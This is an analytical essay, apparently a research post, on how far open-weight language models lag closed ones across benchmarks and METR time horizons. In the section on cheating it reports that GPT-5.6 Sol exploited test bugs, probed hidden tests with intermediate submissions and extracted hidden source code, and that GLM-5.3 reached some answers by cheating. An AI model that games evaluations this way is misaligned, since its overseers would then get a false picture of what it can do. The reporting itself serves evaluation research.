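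Raschka reports the shortest lag of 2026. He compared models on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. The index uses the same statistical approach as Epoch's. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it was level with Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led at that point with 368 points to Kimi's 337.

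By the same count, Moonshot AI's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. So the 64-day lag is for one developer's best release on the day it came out.

### Public and private questions

The longest lags in the table of averages come from question-answering tests. One analysis splits its benchmarks into nine public and eight private ones, based on whether outsiders can see the test, so its two averages don't separate question answering from agent tasks.

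Most of the benchmarks, public and private, are static. The only ones that consist of long agent tasks are Terminal-Bench, which is public, and METR's time horizons, which are private. Two others, Aider Polyglot and WeirdML, consist of programming problems. The rest contain questions on science, mathematics or general knowledge, comprehension tests on long stories, or visual puzzles. The eight-to-ten-month lag is therefore largely a lag on questions and puzzles that developers can't easily study in advance.

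Two agent-task benchmarks are too few for a separate average, and METR's horizons add no data on open-weight models from 2026. The analysis's data points, about 110 in all, also vary in quality. Developers reported many of the older public scores themselves, while independent evaluators ran GPQA Diamond, two of the mathematics sets, and most of the private tests.

A newer question-answering test supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI asked models about 60 photographs taken during the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. The test measures visual and spatial reasoning, which may be a weak point for open-weight models, so the same lag can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of questions.

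### Time horizons for question sets

Exam scores would be easier to compare with time horizons if both were in minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried to express results in minutes for nine existing benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, two sets of competition mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. METR combined published scores with estimates of how long each question takes a person, and ran no new tests.

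The quality of the time estimates varies. For GPQA Diamond, METR averaged the times that two experts gave for each question. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, METR divided the exam's 180 minutes among 15 questions and assumed that the hardest takes five times as long as the easiest.

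Multiple-choice tests also need a correction for guessing. With c for the chance of guessing correctly and the other symbols as before, the success curve becomes

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h50 − log2 t)))

GPQA questions have four options, so c, the chance of guessing correctly, is 0.25. A model whose horizon equals a question's length should answer correctly 62.5% of the time, because it solves it half the time and guesses correctly in a quarter of the remaining cases.

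When only an overall score was available, METR set b to 0.6, its average on METR's own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. When METR's own tasks were used to test this shortcut, its horizons were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 25% error in the horizon shifts the estimated lag by about five weeks.

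METR did not calculate a lag for open-weight models, but its formula can supply a rough one. Suppose that all GPQA questions take the same time. Llama 3.1 405B's 51% and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56% then correspond to success rates of 35% and 41% after removing lucky guesses. The gap is

[ln(0.413 / 0.587) − ln(0.347 / 0.653)] / 0.6 = 0.47 doublings

so Sonnet's horizon on these questions would be about 1.4 times Llama's. METR found that horizons on science questions, mathematics and programming doubled every two to six months. At those rates the gap is worth one to three months, in line with the 33 days from the matched-model rule.

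The conversion stops working at high scores. Under the same assumption, one more correct answer raises the implied horizon by about 3% at a score of 57%, but by about 17% at 96%. Question length also becomes a poor guide to difficulty. METR found that GPT-4 Turbo did much worse on GPQA questions that take people longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well on them as on quick ones. When length hardly affects success, no particular length marks the point where the model starts to fail. The strongest models of 2025 already scored this high, so GPQA can't give a meaningful horizon lag for the open-weight models of 2026.

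Horizons in the study also differed between kinds of work. Closed models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics and programming, with METR's own tasks in the middle of this group. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. Horizons on these tasks grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind, a longer delay than almost any measured between open-weight and closed models.

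## Why could the two kinds of test give different lags?

Open-weight models lag further on long agent tasks in some comparisons but not in others. AISI found lags of about four months on narrow cyber tasks and up to seven on a 20-hour attack, but GLM-5 was further behind on Epoch AI's mixed index than on Lyptus Research's cyberattack tasks. Any explanation has to account for both results. Delays between finishing a closed model and releasing it can't explain the differences, because they change a model's lag by the same amount on every test.

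### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n. Setting p^n to one half and solving for n gives the agent's 50% horizon in steps:

n50 = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps the agent survives half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
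| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% doubles the horizon, which takes the closed frontier about four months at recent rates. Raising it from 90% to 91% lengthens the horizon by only 12%, or about three weeks of progress. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to show that horizons can keep growing exponentially while gains in step accuracy shrink. Short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is on long tasks.

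However, compounding alone doesn't change the lag. Suppose closed models reach 98% in January and 99% in May, and an open-weight model reaches 98% in July. The January model is the first closed model to match it, whether the test has one step or 34, so the lag is six months either way. But compounding can make the difference between 98% and 99% easier to detect. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, one percentage point is about two questions, which is within the measurement error. A rule that counts statistical ties as matches, like Epoch AI's, could match the open-weight model with the May model and shorten the lag to two months.

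The lag can truly differ between the two kinds of test only if some ability, such as noticing and repairing mistakes, matters on long tasks but not on exams. An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps but repairs half of them does as well as one that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none. Two models with identical exam scores could then differ by a factor of two in horizon, or about four months of progress, because only one of them recovers well from mistakes.

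### Long sums

Sinha and colleagues measured how reliably models carry out a long but simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to plan. They tested models from Qwen3 and Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, was getting the total right less than half the time.

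Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but did worse the more errors the history contained. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Bigger models were just as prone to it, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were not. All the models tested were open-weight, so the experiment doesn't show whether closed models cope better with their own mistakes.

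A second experiment did compare the two groups. It looked for the longest sum each model could get right in a single response at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |

GPT-5 leads R1 by up to 4.4 doublings, compared with 2.3 on METR's TH1.0 tasks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also closed, is barely ahead of R1, so the table mostly shows GPT-5's lead over all the other models rather than a general weakness of open-weight models.

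Reliability on long sums doesn't guarantee a long time horizon either. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six steps in one response, while R1, built from the same base model, managed over 100. But on METR's agent tasks, R1's horizon was only about two minutes longer than V3's. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks, which can go wrong in many more ways.

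### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the compounding idea to METR's data, using minutes of human work instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Ord found that this rule fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, despite having one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

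Two results conflict with a single constant failure rate. A constant rate implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times as long. A constant rate also implies that success falls steadily as tasks get longer, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes R1's 26.9-minute horizon.

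Repeated runs provide a more direct test. If the rate were constant, GPT-5 would have a 40% to 63% chance of succeeding on each run of a task that takes between 90 minutes and three hours. All six runs of a task would then have the same result only 5% to 7% of the time, or less for tasks close to GPT-5's horizon. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of these tasks. Across all models and task lengths, Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent and METR's fitted success rates were right.

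This pattern suggests that many long tasks contain something a particular agent can't do, rather than many small chances of a mistake. Longer tasks are more likely to contain such an obstacle, so an open-weight model with a narrower range of skills would fall further behind as tasks get longer, even if it were just as reliable at the things it can do.

Compounding can still be part of the explanation if the error rate differs between tasks. An agent that is 99.9% accurate per step on one 69-step task and 95% accurate per step on another will complete the first 93% of the time and the second 3% of the time. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Error rates appear to vary widely between tasks. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that ignoring this variation makes METR's 80% horizons roughly ten times too long.

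In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant failure rate because a new fit to METR's data had convinced him that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's success curves can't support this conclusion. Even if every task has a constant failure rate, some tasks can have a higher rate than others. Among very long tasks, almost all the successes then come from those with low rates. This flattens the combined success curve, so the failure rate appears to fall during a task even though it is constant within each one.

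Zhao instead compares how often one run succeeds with how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on an otherwise similar two-hour task. The curves of these two success rates against task length should therefore be exactly one doubling of length apart. If the failure rate fell during a task, the curves would be at least that far apart, and if it rose, they would be closer together.

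For each of the five strongest models on TH1.0, the curves were less than one doubling apart when Zhao used pairs of runs from separate batches. No model's results showed a falling rate. The gap between the curves could mean that errors build up, or that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest, and METR's data can't show which. The result also depends on several untested assumptions, and it disappears on TH1.1 when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed people doing. All five models had horizons of at least 100 minutes, longer than any open-weight model's on TH1.0, so the result doesn't show that open-weight models are worse at recovering.

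There is some evidence that newer generations of models recover better from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by a newer model, and found the newer one much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. METR reported that R1 kept patching broken code when it should have started again, which seems closer to the older model's behaviour. But nobody scored recovery in those R1 runs, so this is only an impression.

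### Scores near the top of a test

Near the top of a static benchmark, small errors in a score become large errors in the lag. The error in the lag is roughly

error in months = error in the score / points the closed frontier gains per month

Between June 2024 and April 2026, the best closed scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 56% to about 96%, or 1.8 points a month. At that rate, a three-point error in a score would shift the estimated lag by less than two months. GPT-6 Astra, released more than four months after GPT-5.5, scored only 0.3 points higher. At that slower rate, the standard error of a 96% score, 1.4 points, would shift the lag by about 20 months. The two models' scores come from different evaluators, so the 20-month figure is unreliable, but a lag calculated from such scores would be mostly noise.

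When scores are bunched together, the lag almost vanishes if a tie counts as catching up, but otherwise one older closed model with a lucky score can make it many months longer. So if saturation is the cause, lags should be unstable on old exams and become stable again when someone writes harder questions. The results on Epoch AI's furniture-assembly questions fit this prediction. Top scores still had room to rise, and open-weight models were about seven months behind, as they were on AISI's 20-hour attack.

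But this can't explain differences from before exam scores neared the maximum. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored only 58% on GPQA, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The research firm SemiAnalysis avoids saturated tests by dividing the history of language models into three eras and using different tests for each. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model of each era. The tests for the reasoning era include competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. R1-0528 matched o1-preview on these after 8.5 months. The tests for the current era are four agent benchmarks covering coding, web research and office work. On these, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

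Those results give a shorter lag on agent tasks than on questions, but they come from different years, and open-weight developers may simply have become faster at copying new methods. Comparing R1 with o1-preview on both kinds of test avoids that problem. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and was slightly better on METR's agent tasks. On SemiAnalysis' reasoning tests, it was still behind, and DeepSeek needed another four months to catch up.

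### Training on answers and training on tasks

Open-weight developers can train their models on the outputs of closed ones, which is called distillation. Distillation may raise exam scores sooner than it lengthens time horizons. A correct answer with its reasoning is a complete example of how to solve an exam question. A transcript of a successful agent run shows how the closed model dealt with its own mistakes, but the open model will make different ones. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model attempts tasks itself and is rewarded for success, so it practices recovering from its own errors.

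If this is right, a model trained mainly by distillation should lag further on long agent tasks than on exams, and agent training should shrink the difference. Sinha and colleagues' results offer some support, since the Qwen3 models that didn't self-condition had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. But the researchers suggest those models may also avoid self-conditioning because their earlier reasoning is left out of later turns, and hiding the history from other models reduced self-conditioning too. METR's guess that basic agent training could significantly raise R1's performance fits the prediction about agent training, but METR didn't test it.

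The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), argues that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on outputs from Claude, probably Claude Fable 5, and that the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use. He puts K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, its lag at release was only 95 days. Part of the difference could arise because K3's published scores all came from its maximum effort setting, which he says typically uses far more tokens than closed models use in similar tests. He infers that K3 was trained on Claude's outputs from the model's behaviour, its release date and Moonshot AI's incentives, rather than from records of how the company trained it.

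Open-weight developers also train directly for agent work. Moonshot AI subtitled its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 "Open Agentic Intelligence", and Sinha and colleagues cite the report as an example of training agents with rewards. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. Heavy agent training could make the lag shorter on agent tasks than on exams, especially if the developer spends less effort on science and general knowledge. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this, with a lag of four months in cyber and six overall.

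This kind of training may help only with tasks that resemble the practice ones. That would be consistent with GLM-5.2 doing much better on Terminal-Bench than on PortBench. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' combined agent tests, yet Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

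### Public test questions

Training on a public test's answers shortens the measured lag only if it helps open-weight models more than closed ones. If both gain equally, the order of the models and the lag stay the same.

Developers can also prepare a model for a test without seeing the answers. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build practice environments that closely mimic the tasks in a public benchmark. METR checked DeepSeek-V3 for memorisation by rewording the questions, but that method won't detect this kind of preparation, because the model has learned to do that kind of task, whatever the wording.

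The best evidence for exposure is that open-weight models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Most benchmarks in both groups are question sets, so agent work can't account for much of the difference. But the two groups cover different subjects, and open-weight models may be weaker at those in the private tests. Exposure can't explain GPT-5's large lead over R1 on long sums, because Sinha and colleagues generated new sums for every test.

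METR's agent tasks are less exposed than public exams because some are private. The tests behind METR's lags and GPQA lags therefore differ in exposure as well as in task length and type of work. A public agent test such as Terminal-Bench could easily overstate the ability of open-weight models more than a private exam does.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

| Explanation | What should happen to the lag | A test |
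|---|---|---|
| Poor recovery from errors | It grows with task length, even when every step needs the same skills | Insert the same mistake into both models' runs and compare how often they repair it |
| Missing skills | It jumps at particular obstacles | Start both models just after the obstacle |
| Saturated scores | It becomes unstable where most models pass | Add harder questions of the same kind |
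| Training | It shrinks on agent tasks after agent training, while exam lags change little | Train one open-weight model further and repeat both tests |
| Public questions | It is longer on unpublished tasks of every length | Write new private versions of public tasks |

The most useful single comparison would plot the lag against task length within one private task set. The tasks would be divided into bands by length, such as 15 to 60 minutes and 4 to 16 hours. In each band, the lag would be measured from the first closed model that succeeded at least as often as the open-weight model. All models would use the same scaffold and token budget, and each band would cover the same subjects.

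The analysis would have to use the actual success rates in each band instead of fitted curves with a common steepness. If every model's curve has the same steepness, a model with a longer horizon has a higher predicted success rate at every length. Each open model would then be matched to the same closed model in every band, so its lag would also be the same in every band, regardless of the actual results.

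It would also take more long tasks than METR has. With 30 tasks in a band and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about nine percentage points if repeated runs of a task nearly always agree. At a typical steepness of b = 0.6, that is an error for each model of 0.6 doublings in task length, or more than two months at current rates. TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which is barely enough to detect a rise as large as the one AISI found.

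Running the same task at several lengths would require fewer tasks. Zhao suggests stopping each task at successive points, repeating the runs and inserting errors. This would separate differences between tasks from self-conditioning and poor recovery. AISI's 32-step attack already has the necessary stages. Starting GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 at step 12, just past the point where GLM-5.2 stalled, would show whether a single obstacle caused its longer lag.

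## What could make a lag based on time horizons wrong?

Errors in time horizons change the lag only when they affect open-weight and closed models differently. If METR's contractors took twice as long as a normal professional on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the lag would stay the same. But if the company hosting an open-weight model runs it badly, only that model's measured horizon falls, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

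### Hosts, scaffolds and budgets

The developer of a closed model maintains an official service for it. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, each with its own software, and the model's performance can vary between hosts. For example, a host might compress the weights to save memory or mishandle the format in which the model requests its tools. METR requires hosts to keep no data, which can exclude the host that runs the model best, even the developer's own service if it stores what users send.

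The success curve gives a rough idea of what a bad host costs. Suppose faults ruin a share f of the runs, whatever the length of the task. The model then succeeds half the time only on tasks where it would otherwise have succeeded with probability 0.5 / (1 − f). With b = 0.6 and a doubling time of 131 days, the effect is:

| Share of runs ruined | Fall in the 50% horizon | Added to the lag |
|---|---|---|
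| 3% | 7% | 14 days |
| 10% | 23% | 49 days |
| 25% | 55% | 151 days |

METR dropped about 3% of R1's runs because of unstable hosting. Counting them as failures would have added about two weeks to the lag. A host that makes the model slightly worse at everything is harder to notice than one that crashes runs, and an evaluator could mistake the weaker performance for the model's real ability.

Scaffolds can also favour closed models. METR chooses a scaffold for each model it tests. Its candidates include general scaffolds, such as ReAct and Triframe, and two that closed developers built for their own models, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Closed developers can also help with the testing. Before METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up Codex and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR had no such help from DeepSeek when it tested R1.

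If an evaluation halves an open-weight model's measured horizon, the doublings rule adds one doubling time to the model's lag. That is 3.6 months at the rate reported for TH2, 4.3 months at TH1.1's rate and 5.4 months at TH1.0's.

The matched-model lag can rise by more, because the closed frontier moves in jumps. Kimi K2 Thinking has a horizon of 58 minutes on TH1.0. The first closed model to reach that level was o3, which gives a lag of 204 days. If Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon were half as long, 29 minutes, it would fall just below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and the lag would be 380 days, almost six months longer.

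Token budgets raise a different problem, because it isn't obvious whether a fair comparison gives models equal tokens or equal money. Most evaluators give every model the same number of tokens. But METR found that open-weight models cost 5 to 28 times less than closed models of the same ability, so the same money could buy many more tokens or attempts with an open-weight model. If attempts were independent, a model that completes 23% of eight-hour tasks in one attempt would complete 93% of them at least once in ten attempts. The real gain would be much smaller, because repeated runs of a task usually all succeed or all fail, and the user still has to recognise the successful attempt.

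Giving each model the same number of tokens suits a comparison of the models themselves. An equal amount of money is more realistic for estimating what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, and would probably give a shorter lag.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

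METR calculated Sol's TH1.1 horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three ways of scoring Sol's cheating attempts can mislead. Counting them all as failures may underestimate its ability, because Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate. METR didn't consider any of the three resulting horizons a robust measurement.

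The highest time horizon is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. For any fixed open-weight model, this changes the estimated lag by 16 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by 20 months if they double every 131 days, as in TH1.1.

An imaginary open-weight model with a three-hour horizon would be about level with GPT-5 on TH1.1. At 131 days per doubling, the doublings rule puts this model 8 months behind Sol if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, 20 months if METR discards them, and 28 months if it counts them as successes. But METR published its Sol results only 10.6 months after GPT-5's release, so the two longer lags would mean that closed models passed GPT-5's level well before GPT-5 came out.

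A faster doubling time for the period between GPT-5 and Sol would remove the contradiction, but that doubling time would also depend on how METR scored Sol. The matched-model lag avoids this problem because the imaginary model is level with GPT-5 however METR scores Sol.

Cheating by the open-weight model can still distort the matched-model lag. If the evaluator misses it, the model's measured time horizon will be too long and the lag too short. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which human reviewers then judge. Evaluators who check less carefully may overestimate open-weight models. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat.

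METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it would be circular to use the trend to choose one of Sol's three horizons and then count that horizon as new evidence for the trend.

### The 16-hour limit

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, but the strongest closed models now fail very few of METR's tasks. METR (2026) called TH1.1 "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February 2026, a month after introducing it.

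Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to show clearly how uncertain time horizon estimates can be. Lee notes that its 12-hour horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Nobody can tell whether progress had really become that fast or the estimate was too high. The estimate's uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that the estimate was very noisy.

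Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is given as "at least 16 hours", so the imaginary open-weight model with a three-hour horizon would be at least 2.4 doublings behind it, or about nine months at 3.6 months per doubling. If Mythos Preview's true horizon were 40 hours, the gap would be 3.7 doublings, or more than 13 months.

The 16-hour limit doesn't affect the matched-model lag as long as open-weight models stay below it. If they followed the trend line through the four open-weight models on TH1.0, they would reach 16 hours around March 2027. TH1.1 could then no longer give a reliable lag, whichever rule was used to calculate it.

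Requiring a higher success rate is one way to get more use out of the existing tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that the tasks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview only at the 50% level, and that requiring 80% or 95% success leaves plenty of room to measure further improvement. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about four hours, well within the range that TH1.1 covers.

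The 80% horizon is only a partial solution, because it depends more than the 50% horizon on the steepness of each model's curve, and a few broken tasks can distort it. Giving every model's curve the same steepness would remove the first problem, but the 80% horizons would then give no new information about the gap.

### Longer tasks and judgment tasks in TH2

METR's main response to the limit was TH2, its new set of measurements released in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. With these, METR could give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a working week instead of only a minimum.

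The cost of timing people helps explain why METR would rely on estimates for such long tasks. It paid its earlier contractors $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses, so one 40-hour attempt would cost $2,000 to $4,000. About half the earlier attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. At that rate, getting four successful attempts at one task would take about eight tries and cost $16,000 to $32,000, and people would probably fail more often on week-long tasks.

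Errors in these estimates would affect closed models more than open-weight ones, because only the strongest models can solve many of the longest tasks. Suppose METR's estimates are right up to ten hours but double the true time at 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon would then be 20 hours instead of 40. The doubling time, counted from o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025, would be 4.8 months instead of 3.7. An open-weight model with a ten-hour horizon would be one doubling behind instead of two, so its lag would be 4.8 months instead of 7.5.

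Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that tasks will keep getting steadily harder for an AI as the time they take humans rises beyond 30 hours. If week-long tasks are barely harder for an AI than two-day ones, a small improvement in a model could double its horizon. The doublings rule would then exaggerate the gap, but a matched-model lag would still compare the right models.

Kinniment and colleagues say in the full title of their post that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure."

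METR also added tasks that depend on judgment. Models failed to design useful AI evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. MIT Technology Review's explanation is that developers have improved models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the result. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to follow.

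The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the judgment tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. These tasks can't yet be used to measure a lag, because a task can reveal one only after a closed model passes it. Once closed models begin to pass, the tasks could show whether open-weight models are further behind on work that is harder for developers to train for.

### Witkin's objections to the human times

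Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results are almost no help in predicting how soon AI could replace knowledge workers. His most serious objection is to METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. METR recruited people for the HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the 2025 paper has only about three successful timings per task. Witkin thinks such a small and unrepresentative group can't show how long the tasks take software engineers in general.

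He also objects that METR paid these people by the hour, so working slowly earned them more. METR did offer bonuses, though. Anyone who completed a task got half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person also got their full hourly rate times that average. At $80 an hour on a task with a four-hour average, taking an extra hour earned $80, while being the fastest earned a bonus of $320. The speed bonus therefore gave a good reason to hurry only to people who thought they could win it.

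METR already presents its times as those of a newcomer to the project, not an expert on it. That answers part of Witkin's objection, but three people is still a small sample.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's calculations while treating the human times as uncertain. If every human time is wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This error cancels in the ratio between models' horizons because all the models share the same tasks. If it affected only one model in a comparison, it would shift the lag by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling.

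Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change would shift a six-month lag calculated with the doublings rule by less than three weeks.

Other errors in the human times cancel only partly. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the open-weight model got the smallest increase and the closed model the largest, the gap would grow by only 0.2 doublings, or 26 days.

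ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the measured lengths of hard tasks are too short relative to those of easy ones. The gap between open-weight and closed models would then be too small when measured in doublings, but the doubling time would be too long, so the two errors would partly offset each other in the lag.

A result from Nguyen and Fithian also supports using horizons to calculate a lag. Their statistical model estimates each AI's general ability on the tasks as well as its horizon. After rescaling, these ability estimates were almost identical to the horizons from a fit like METR's. So the ratio between two published horizons seems to measure the difference in ability well, even between 2 and 30 minutes, where task length is a weak predictor of difficulty. The horizons of DeepSeek's 2025 models were mostly in or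 near that range.

Witkin also objects that some tasks have public answers, and any error this causes doesn't cancel out as easily when open and closed models are compared. About 34% of HCAST tasks have published solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families in METR's 2025 paper. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

In a matched comparison, the open-weight model is by definition newer than the closed one, so its developer has had longer to collect any task solutions posted online. Public solutions therefore tend to make the measured lag too short, even if both companies gather training data in the same way.

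### Realistic work

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. In the 2025 paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks this should have been METR's main result. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it.

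A lag depends more on how fast models improve at messy work than on how often they succeed at it. If every model's horizon on realistic tasks were a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, the ratios between models' horizons would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at about the same rate on messy and clean tasks, which suggests that a given ratio would also correspond to about the same number of months. But most of the models they tested were closed, so this doesn't show that messier work lowers the performance of open-weight and closed models equally.

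The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, makes a similar argument using records of real research inside AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for faulty tools and unclear or impossible assignments. Horizons projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

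METR expected some of this difference. Naam acknowledges that METR knew its contractors could take up to ten times as long as an expert in the field. Dividing the benchmark horizons by ten still leaves them three to four times too long. Naam also says that METR understands the gap between benchmarks and real work and is trying to improve its tasks.

OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check of his argument. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the company's success rates for two lengths of task. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives these horizons:

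| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. This supports Naam's claim that reliable performance on real work is improving much more slowly than benchmark trends imply. But each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizons come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data. The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's data and this calculation uses it unadjusted.

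OpenAI's success rates also depend on what its staff ask agents to do. Agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs that involved writing software to run models. If staff gave agents more monitoring jobs, the overall rate would rise even if the models didn't improve. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give agents, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

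The lag between open-weight and closed models would be wrong if horizons on real work grow more slowly than TH2's rate, but not merely because those horizons are short. An open-weight model two doublings behind has a lag of 7.2 months at TH2's rate, but ten months if horizons on real work double every five months. The gap could also be a different size on real work, and the OpenAI and Google records don't compare open-weight models with closed ones.

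### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

| Source of error | Does it affect open-weight and closed models alike? | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
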